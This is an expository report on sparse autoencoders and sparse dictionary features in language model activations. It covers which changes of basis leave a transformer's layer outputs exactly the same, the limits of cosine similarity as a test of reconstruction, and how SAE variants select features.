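# Sparse dictionary features as a basis for language model activations, and how to test whether a change of basis preserves layer outputs

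## What does it mean to use learned features as a basis?

Sparse dictionary features are learned directions that researchers use to rewrite the internal state of a language model in a form people can interpret. The state is a list of numbers, often several thousand for each word or word fragment in the text, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A dictionary method replaces this list with a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Many of the directions have a recognisable meaning, such as "this text is in Korean", so the sum can serve as a rough description of what the model represents at that point. Researchers often call this a change of basis, though the term is only partly accurate.

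### Inside the model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and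 colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations. In this report, an activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so every token has a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At any depth the stream is simply the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones; the Llama model in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) has 4,096. One layer amounts to two additions, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write roughly like this:

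ĥ = h + a

h′ = ĥ + m

Here h is the stream entering the layer. The attention block computes the vector a from a normalised copy of h, and the MLP block computes the vector m from a normalised copy of ĥ. The vectors a and m are layer updates, and the sum h′ is the layer output.

A layer's output is easily confused with its update, which causes trouble because the output contains the whole input. Suppose the stream enters a layer as (100, 0) and the layer's blocks add (0, 10), giving an output of (100, 10). A procedure that only copied the input would come close to the right output while missing everything the layer did. The proportions in real models can be similar. Csordás and colleagues measured the length of each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school maths problems. The ratio stayed relatively high through the first half of the model, fell sharply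 near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

### Bases and dictionaries

A basis for a space is a set of directions from which every vector can be built as a weighted sum in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates, and a space of d dimensions needs exactly d directions. For example, the vector (3, 4) has coordinates 3 and 4 in the ordinary basis, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coordinates 3.5 and −0.5 in the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1). Changing the basis changes the coordinates but not the vector. In general, if the columns of a matrix B are the new basis directions, then x = Bc gives the vector x from its coordinates c, and c = B⁻¹x gives the coordinates from the vector, so no information is lost.

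The standard coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason for dimension 1,207 to mean anything. The neurons inside an MLP block differ because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately, which makes their directions special.

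If we add a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), to the ordinary pair, the vector (3, 4) is still 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, but it is also 5 of the third. There are infinitely many such descriptions, because the coefficients 3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t and t give (3, 4) for any number t. A set like this, with more directions than dimensions, is called overcomplete. It is not strictly a basis, because a vector no longer has unique coordinates. Engineers call it a dictionary, and they choose among the descriptions by using as few directions as possible. Under that rule, (3, 4) has one description, a coefficient of 5 on the third direction.

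The rule does not always give a unique description. The vector (4, 3) is 4 of the first direction plus 3 of the second, or 1.75 of the first plus 3.75 of the third. Both descriptions use two directions, and no description uses one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a condition that rules out such ties. If each description uses at most k directions, it is enough that no combination of at most 2k directions cancels to zero, because subtracting one description of a vector from a different one would give such a combination. The toy dictionary meets this condition for k = 1, since no two of its directions are parallel, but not for k = 2, since 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second minus the third is zero.

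That settles the coefficients for a given dictionary. Peng and colleagues also prove a stronger result about the choice of dictionary. If activations are exact sums of at most K directions from some well-behaved dictionary, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, then no other well-behaved dictionary describes the same activations with fewer directions per input, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. As a partial check, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger one, which is considerably more stability than many people in the field expected.

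In practice the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that encodes an activation into a few non-zero coefficients and decodes them back into a vector. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the result as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature direction of length 1, each f is its coefficient, and b is a fixed offset. Their model had 512 neurons in its MLP block, and their dictionaries ran from 512 directions up to 131,072, or 256 for every dimension. The "≈" is a second departure from a true change of basis, quite separate from the overcompleteness. The sum usually misses the activation by some amount, the reconstruction error, and no inverse matrix is available to recover it.

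### Why expect the directions to mean anything?

One could run this procedure on any set of vectors. Researchers run it on language models because of two hypotheses, both prompted by the difficulty of interpreting individual neurons.

Some neurons seem to stand for one thing, as researchers had hoped, but many respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by training classifiers that could use only a handful of neurons at a time. In early layers, they found features such as the compound "social security" spread across several neurons, each of which also fired on many unrelated phrases. In middle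 layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property, such as the text being Python code, but they thought their methods could not firmly establish this.

If the neuron is the wrong unit, a direction that spans many neurons might be a better one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents features of its input as directions in activation space, and that several features present at once appear as a weighted sum of their directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis the form most people now use. Part of the motivation was an older result about word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The evidence is more mixed than that famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set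 of word vectors, scored 75% on an early analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

How well a linear classifier can read information from a model's activations can depend on which features it looks for. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of moves from the board game Othello, then used linear classifiers to read the state of the board from its activations. They first tried to classify the piece on each square as black or white, which gave 62–75% accuracy. Classifying it as the current player's or the opponent's gave 99%, which showed that the board state was linearly readable.

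Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form looks false. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle, which takes two dimensions to represent, not a single direction. The weak form has many supporting cases, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can count as an exception. To fix this, they propose stating the claim for one feature, in one model, at one location, on one body of data, which seems sensible.

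The second hypothesis, superposition, is that models store more features than they have dimensions. This would explain polysemantic neurons, because a model with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed superposition in a tiny network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with one another, but this usually causes little error if they are rarely active together.

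A d-dimensional space can hold at most d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features, with at most k active at a time, and read each one off approximately with a linear probe. Under this bound, doubling the number of features adds relatively few dimensions, while doubling the number active at once takes about four times as many.

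These results show what is possible and how toy networks behave. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called it very unclear how much carries over to real models. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites further work in which polysemantic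 neurons arose incidentally from noise or from a sparsity penalty.

Still, if both hypotheses hold, activations are sparse sums of many directions, and we might recover those directions by searching for a set that can rebuild each activation from only a few of its members. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and identifies the search as sparse dictionary learning, a problem already studied in the 1990s. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some deep sense composed of such features or the features are only a convenient description after the fact.

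### Cosine similarity

People most often quote cosine similarity to show how well a rewritten activation matches the original. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have cosine 1. The measure also depends on the coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that rotations and uniform scaling preserve it, but invertible linear maps in general do not.

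Whether a cosine similarity is high depends on which vectors are being compared. For two adjacent layers' updates on unrelated tokens, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports an average cosine of about −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so even 0.2 would be unusually high. In the toy layer from earlier, by contrast, the input (100, 0) and the output (100, 10) have a cosine of 0.995, even though the input contains none of the layer's update. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) finds cosines above 0.95 between the outputs of adjacent late layers in real models. A reconstruction that has a cosine of 0.95 with a layer's output may therefore be no closer to it than the previous layer's output is.

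### Three senses of "preserved"

The claim that a change of basis preserves a layer's output can mean that the vector stays the same, that the model's predictions stay the same, or that the computation works the same way. An exact change of basis preserves all three if every matrix that reads from or writes to the activation is adjusted to match, but an approximate one may preserve some but not others.

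If the vector is exactly the same, the predictions must be too, since the rest of the model is a fixed function of it. But a nearly identical vector doesn't guarantee nearly identical predictions. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, replaced a layer's step with a simple fitted map that acts on one token at a time, ran the remaining layers, and measured both the error in the vector and the shift in the next-token probabilities. Across seven small models, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, so vector error often predicts the shift fairly well but sometimes predicts it poorly. Linear replacement maps had slightly lower vector error than small neural networks (0.41 against 0.43) but shifted the predictions almost twice as far. In principle, a large vector error can also leave the predictions unchanged if it lies along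 directions that later layers ignore.

Two systems can make the same predictions through different computations. For example, one program can add a column of numbers from the top and another from the bottom, and their totals will always match. This matters for language models because people want to use features to explain how a model reached an answer and to predict what it will do on untested inputs. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between a feature being present in an activation and the model using it. The 99% accuracy on Othello boards shows that the board can be read from the activations. Testing whether later layers depend on it requires changing that part of the activation and checking whether the model's moves change accordingly.

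## Which changes of basis leave a layer's output exactly the same?

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved that a transformer's predictions stay the same when the residual stream and its weights are rotated together, a property it called computational invariance. The theorem covers orthogonal matrices, which are rotations with or without a reflection and preserve every length and angle. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q and I is the identity matrix, so multiplying by Qᵀ undoes multiplying by Q.

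### A single block

Leaving normalisation aside for now, attention blocks and MLP blocks both have roughly the form

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

W_in reads from the stream and W_out writes to it. In an MLP block, σ is a function that acts on each neuron separately. In an attention block, it stands for the whole process of comparing tokens and mixing information between them. Suppose the stream holds Qx instead of x. Replace W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out, and call the new block F′. Then

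F′(Qx) = Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x) = Q F(x)

The rotation cancels before σ acts, so the input to σ is unchanged and the argument holds for any σ. The neurons' values and the attention pattern also stay the same, and only the vectors passed between blocks change.

For example, let x = (3, −1), let both weight matrices be the identity, and let σ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The original block outputs (3, 0). Now let Q be the quarter turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so x becomes (1, 3). The cosine between (3, −1) and (1, 3) is 0, but no information is lost, because reversing the turn recovers x exactly. With adjusted weights, the block turns (1, 3) back to (3, −1), applies ReLU to get (3, 0), and turns the result to (0, 3). Reversing the turn on this output gives exactly the original output, (3, 0).

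With unadjusted weights, ReLU acts directly on (1, 3). Neither entry is negative, so the output is also (1, 3), which rotates back to (3, −1). This has a cosine of 0.949 with the correct output, (3, 0), even though the block left its input unchanged. In the rotated basis the correct output is (0, 3), which has a cosine of 0 with (3, 0) if we forget to rotate it back.

### Why normalisation restricts the choice

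Without normalisation, a much larger set of changes would be exact. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, show that any invertible matrix S would then do, with S⁻¹ in place of Qᵀ. (They wanted to know how much of a model outsiders can reconstruct by querying it. Models that differ only by such a change give identical answers, so no number of queries can tell them apart.)

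In practice each block reads a normalised copy of the stream. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. For a vector of d dimensions and length ‖x‖, that is

N(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Since ‖Qx‖ = ‖x‖, we have N(Qx) = √d · Qx / ‖x‖ = Q N(x), so rotating before normalization gives the same result as rotating after it. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The equality still holds because the quantity they add it to is the same for x and Qx.

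Doubling the first coordinate shows why other matrices fail. The vector we get by doubling after normalisation is 2 times as long as the one we get by doubling before it for (1, 0), about 1.58 times as long for (1, 1), and the same length for (0, 1). Because this ratio depends on the input, no fixed matrix in the next block can correct for it. Multiplying all coordinates by the same positive number is fine, because RMSNorm divides it out (apart from the effect of the small constant). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the symmetry of the residual stream as a positive number times an orthogonal matrix, the same for all layers.

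Real RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. A rotation mixes coordinates whose scales differ, so the order of scaling and rotating matters. The usual remedy is to fold the scales into the weights. If diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of scales, the block computes W_in diag(γ) N(x). We can multiply W_in by diag(γ) in advance, which leaves a plain RMSNorm and does not change the output because it only regroups the product. After a rotation Q, the new reading matrix is W_in diag(γ) Qᵀ.

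Far fewer changes of basis preserve the output if the scales stay in place as one number per coordinate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that orthogonal changes can then only reorder coordinates and flip their signs, as long as no two coordinates share the same scale in every normalisation layer. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair.

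Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. Subtracting the mean removes any component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation generally moves that direction. In two dimensions, subtracting the mean takes (1, 1) to (0, 0), so LayerNorm erases this vector in the original basis. The quarter turn sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1), whose mean is already zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change it in the rotated basis.

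Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the mean subtraction into the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, so the normaliser has nothing left to subtract. They fold the scales into the next weights as before, which leaves RMSNorm up to a constant. Carlini and colleagues instead keep LayerNorm and restrict Q to matrices that send the all-ones direction to itself or its opposite.

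### From one block to the whole model

The stream is a running sum, so every term must be in the same basis. If the stream holds Qh and a block adds Qa, the result is Q(h + a), the original sum rotated by Q. If the block still added a, the result would be Qh + a, which is not a rotated version of anything the original model computed. The embedding must also be rotated because it supplies the first term of the sum, as must any bias that a block adds to its output. The unembedding matrix needs an extra factor of Qᵀ to cancel the rotation just before the model computes its token scores.

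Computers round numbers, so "exact" in practice means equal up to rounding. Sweeney applied random permitted reorderings and sign flips to seven models, and the largest difference in outputs was 0.000128. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which LayerNorm does not permit, gave a difference of 105.8, and leaving the output biases of the small model TinyLlama untransformed gave 10.1. Valid and faulty changes of basis are therefore easy to tell apart, which makes a known rotation a useful control for other tests.

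### Inside the blocks

The theorem concerns the stream, not the hidden layer of an MLP, where the neurons are. For a matrix S to be an exact change of basis there, it would need to satisfy

S σ(z) = σ(S z)

for every z, a condition that Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, state for network components in general. Functions that act on each number separately satisfy it for very few matrices. With z = (3, −1), applying ReLU and then the quarter turn gives (0, 3), whereas the quarter turn followed by ReLU gives (1, 3). For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, Theus and colleagues allow only reorderings of the neurons. ReLU permits slightly more, since one can double a neuron's input and halve its outgoing weights.

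One can still rotate the hidden values after the non-linear function, but this adds a step each time the model runs. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) does this to help store every weight and activation in 4 bits, which reduces the memory and computation the model needs. Four bits allow only 16 different values, which must cover the whole range, so storing the numbers this way is difficult when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. A rotation spreads the large values over all coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, rotation removed the outliers from the activations and left the model's output unchanged before rounding, so the outliers depended partly on the choice of basis.

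Rounding to 4 bits raised Llama 2 70B's perplexity by at most 0.47. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect score is 1. The rotation didn't contribute to the increase, because it leaves the model's output exactly the same.

Attention allows some changes of basis that the MLP hidden layer does not. Its scores depend on dot products between query and key vectors, so applying the same rotation to both leaves the scores unchanged. But many models use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, after the weight matrices have produced them. A general rotation applied after RoPE cannot be merged into those weight matrices, so QuaRot performs it as a separate step.

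### What a change of basis does to cosine similarity

Rotating two vectors together preserves their cosine similarity, but rotating only one can change it to almost any value. For example, rotating (3, −1) counterclockwise by 90° gives (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original vector.

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) uses this failure to protect privacy. A user computes the token embeddings on their own machine and sends them to a server that runs the rest of the model. The server can often recover the text by finding the token in the public embedding table with the highest cosine similarity to each vector. If the user secretly rotates the embeddings and supplies matching weights, this direct comparison stops working, but the server still computes the same function. In experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of tokens that attackers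 could recover within ten guesses fell from over 35% to at most 1.3%. The rotated vectors still held the information, and the server could still measure their lengths and the distances between them.

If the matrix is not orthogonal, transforming both vectors does not help. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Doubling the first coordinate gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), with dot product 3 and lengths √5, so the cosine is now 0.6. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes the general rule as

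cos(Su, Sv) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv)), with G = SᵀS

Changing the basis is equivalent to keeping the original vectors and using a different inner product, which is the rule for measuring lengths and angles. If the change-of-basis matrix is orthogonal, G is the identity and the inner product stays the same. If the change of basis doubles the first coordinate, G multiplies that coordinate's contribution to the inner product by four.

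Cain tested the effect on two small image classifiers by inserting an invertible matrix just before the final linear layer and its inverse into that layer. With no normaliser in between, any invertible matrix preserved the layer's output exactly, so every prediction stayed the same. But the cosine similarities between pairs of images changed by an average of 0.13 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for photographs. Each image's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list), so typically one or two of the ten had changed.

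*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives good reasons not to use a similarity measure that is unaffected by invertible maps. Such a measure ignores the scale of every direction, so two networks that agree only in their smallest components can score as well as two that agree only in their largest. It also gives the same score to any representation with at least as many dimensions as there are data points.

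It is better to map a vector back to the original coordinates before computing the cosine. For a dictionary, this means comparing the original activation with the decoded vector, not with the list of coefficients. Using the original coordinates also fixes the inner product, so two people who test the same reconstruction get the same cosine.

Other objects tied to the coordinates have to move along with the basis. If we rotate a model by Q, each feature direction d of its SAE becomes Qd and the encoder's reading matrix takes an extra Qᵀ, after which the coefficients are the same as before. Sweeney shows how much a partial adjustment can cost. A small set of fine-tuned weight changes gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an accuracy of 0.945 at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. After a change of basis, the accuracy was 0.944 with correctly transformed weight changes, but 0.523 when the transformation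 reordered the coordinates and omitted the sign flips. (Two separately trained models are another matter, since no exact rotation need connect them.)

### What deleting directions costs

Ashkboos and colleagues make a model smaller by rotating the stream and then deleting some of its coordinates, since rotation alone does not shrink the model. They run sample text through the model and find the principal components of the stream at each block. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the activations' total squared length lies along each. They rotate the stream so that these directions become the coordinates, then delete the last ones together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The best directions differ from block to block, so each block gets its own Q, and an extra matrix on the path around the block converts the stream from one basis to the next.

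Everything up to the deletion is exact. Afterwards there is no inverse, because two activations that differ only along deleted directions have become the same vector. The perplexity on Wikipedia text rises as follows:

| Directions deleted | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | OPT 66B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 3.32 | 9.33 |
| 10% | 5.89 | 3.69 | 9.43 |
| 20% | 6.64 | 4.25 | 9.57 |
| 30% | 8.12 | 5.05 | 9.85 |

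Choosing a good basis first matters a great deal, because when the researchers deleted the smallest columns or rows in the original coordinates instead, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions. Even with a good basis, the loss on other tasks can be larger than the table suggests. With a quarter of the directions removed, OPT 66B kept 99% of its average accuracy on five benchmarks, Llama 2 70B kept 96%, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 87%. The paper's abstract gives higher figures for Llama 2 70B and Phi-2, 99% and 90%, but those were measured after some further training to recover lost accuracy.

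The sample text also affects the result. Llama 2 7B scored 69.0 on the benchmarks before deletion. After the same level of deletion, it scored 60.9 when the sample consisted of instructions and answers, and 55.5 when the sample came from Wikipedia. A direction that looks dispensable on one kind of text may be important for processing another.

Principal components also rank directions by the size of the activations along them, which can differ from how much those directions matter to the output. Suppose activations have an average squared size of 1 along one direction and 4 along another, but the model's output is ten times as sensitive to errors along the first. Under this ranking we would delete the first, causing damage of 1 × 10 = 10, while deleting the second would cause damage of only 4 × 1 = 4.

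Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, build this sensitivity into the choice. They measure damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two next-token distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small error e in the activation, the divergence is approximately

½ eᵀHe

where H is a matrix that records how strongly the output reacts to errors in each direction. This is again a change of inner product, with H now weighting directions by their effect on the predictions. Thrash and colleagues held the size of the error fixed in Llama 3.2 3B and varied only its direction. Errors that H rated as more serious generally did shift the predictions further.

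They then chose which directions to delete by combining H with the size of the activations. With 30% of directions deleted from the same model, this choice gave a KL divergence of 0.94 and a perplexity of 30, compared with 1.58 and 57 for the SliceGPT choice. The intact model's perplexity was 11.8, so even the better choice did a lot of harm. Average benchmark accuracy improved modestly, from 47.4% to 49.4%, compared with 60.6% for the intact model. The improvement could disappear when few directions were deleted. Phi-3 Medium with 10% deleted, for example, scored 72.6% with the new method and 72.8% with the old one.

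### Why a sparse autoencoder falls outside the theorem

An SAE's dictionary is overcomplete, but extra width alone would not rule out an exact change of basis. Theus and colleagues show that a tall matrix O with orthonormal columns can map a stream into a larger space without loss. Such a matrix still satisfies OᵀO = I, as the derivation requires, and RMSNorm needs only a constant correction for the new number of dimensions. However, the coordinates in the larger space are generally not sparse, whereas the purpose of an SAE is to produce sparse ones.

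An SAE encoder selects a few directions for each activation, and that selection is not linear. Take the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), in which (3, 4) is 5 of the third direction. Suppose a block adds (1, −1), giving (4, 3). If we had only rotated the basis, we could add the coordinates of the two vectors. Adding the dictionary coefficients gives 1 of the first direction, −1 of the second and 5 of the third, which decodes correctly to (4, 3) but uses all three directions when two are enough. To get a sparse description back, the encoder must select directions again, and no matrix folded into the block's weights can do that for every input.

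Normalisation also fails. The vector (4, 3) has length 5, but when it is written as 1.75 times the first direction plus 3.75 times the third, the vector of coefficients has length 4.14, so RMSNorm applied to the coefficients would divide by the wrong number.

Finally, an SAE's reconstruction x̂ differs from the activation x by an error e = x − x̂. A block that reads x̂ computes F(x̂) instead of F(x), and its weights cannot restore e. The part an SAE leaves out varies from token to token, whereas slicing discards the same directions for every token. Carrying e alongside the coefficients would recover every layer output exactly, but the features would still not describe part of each activation.

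## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into features?

For an activation x and a dictionary of M directions, the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder usually take the form

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, b_dec, from the activation. It then takes the dot product of the result with each of the M rows of W_enc and adds a bias to each, which gives one score per feature. The non-linear function σ sets most scores to zero, and the rest are the coefficients f. The decoder multiplies each feature direction, a column of W_dec, by its coefficient, sums the results, and adds b_dec back. Only σ selects features, and the main types of SAE differ mostly in which σ they use and how they train it.

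The dictionary from earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), can also encode the activation (3, 4.5). If the encoder's rows are the same three directions, and the offset and biases are zero, the scores are 3, 4.5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4. If we allow only one nonzero coefficient, we keep the third, because among directions of length 1 the one with the highest score leaves the smallest error. The reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The error has length 0.3, which is 0.055 of the activation's length, and the reconstruction's cosine similarity with the activation is 0.998.

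The language-model SAEs of 2023 used ReLU for σ. In this example, all three scores are positive, so ReLU keeps all three, and the reconstruction counts the same content twice. A bias of −4.5 on every score removes the first two features but also reduces the third from 5.4 to 0.9.

| Rule for σ | Coefficients | Reconstruction | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 3, 4.5, 5.4 | (6.24, 8.82) | 1.00 |
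| ReLU, bias of −4.5 | 0, 0, 0.9 | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.83 |
| Keep only the largest score | 0, 0, 5.4 | (3.24, 4.32) | 0.055 |

Training can reduce the damage by lengthening rows of the encoder. If the third row is six times as long and its bias is −27, the coefficient is 6 × 5.4 − 27 = 5.4, which is correct. But the activation 6 × (0.6, 0.8) would then get a coefficient of 9 instead of 6.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

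Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, is a more direct measure of sparsity, but it doesn't change when a coefficient moves slightly, so it provides no gradient for training.

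Training could keep lowering the L1 penalty without setting any coefficient to zero. Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every feature direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction the same. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every feature direction at 1. This also makes coefficients easier to interpret, since a coefficient of 5 always contributes a vector of length 5.

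A more serious problem is that the penalty grows with the size of coefficients as well as their number. With λ = 1, a coefficient of f on the third direction in the example gives a loss of (5.4 − f)² + 0.09 + f, which is lowest at f = 4.9. This effect, called shrinkage, lowers the coefficient by 0.5 without making the description any sparser. The reconstruction is now (2.94, 3.92). Its cosine with the activation is still 0.998, because only its length has changed, but the relative error has nearly doubled, from 0.055 to 0.108.

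The subtraction is λ/2 regardless of the coefficient's size, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a feature whose coefficient should be 1 but shrinks to 0.5. To measure shrinkage over a whole dataset, they divide the average of ‖x̂‖² by the average of x̂ · x. This ratio is 1 for an SAE without shrinkage, even if its reconstructions are imperfect, and 4.9/5.4, or about 0.91, for the shrunken reconstruction above. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on a one-layer language model, the ratio fell further below 1 as λ rose.

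One remedy is to train the SAE as usual and enlarge the coefficients afterwards. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained SAE and refitted only the scale and offset of each feature's score. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to their own improved design. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI instead recomputed the best coefficients for each activation, which also closed only part of the gap to an SAE trained without the penalty. So the L1 penalty probably leads to worse directions as well as smaller coefficients.

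### Selecting features without an L1 penalty on their size

The improved design, the gated SAE, determines whether a feature is active separately from how large its coefficient should be. The L1 penalty applies only to the part that determines whether a feature is active. At many of the sites that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated SAE needed about half as many active features as the earlier design to preserve the model's predictions equally well. However, each training step takes 50% more computation. A yes-or-no gate provides no useful gradient, so an extra loss trains the gate's scores to reconstruct the activation by themselves.

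Gao and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This prevents the shrinkage that L1 causes and lets the researcher choose L0 directly. However, every token gets exactly k features, so a full stop gets as many as the last word of a complicated argument. The dictionary also becomes tuned to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues kept many more than k features after training, reconstruction became substantially worse.

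BatchTopK lets the number of features vary from token to token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) process n tokens together and keep the n × k highest scores across the batch. In their experiments, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. However, this makes a token's coefficients depend on the other tokens in its batch. To remove this dependence, Bussmann et al. switch to a fixed threshold after training, which they estimate by averaging the lowest score kept in each batch over many batches.

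In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned threshold θ. A score above θ passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. In the example, a threshold of 5 gives the coefficients 0, 0 and 5.4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train this SAE with a penalty on L0 itself. For any single activation, a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing, so training again has no slope to follow. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly, because raising a threshold cuts off the scores just above it. They estimate the slope of this average from scores in a narrow window around the threshold.

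JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, but reaching a particular L0 usually requires training several SAEs with different values of λ. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do. These features tend to be harder to interpret, although they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with two penalties. One grows with the squared distance from a chosen L0, and the other, on very frequent features, can eliminate those that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

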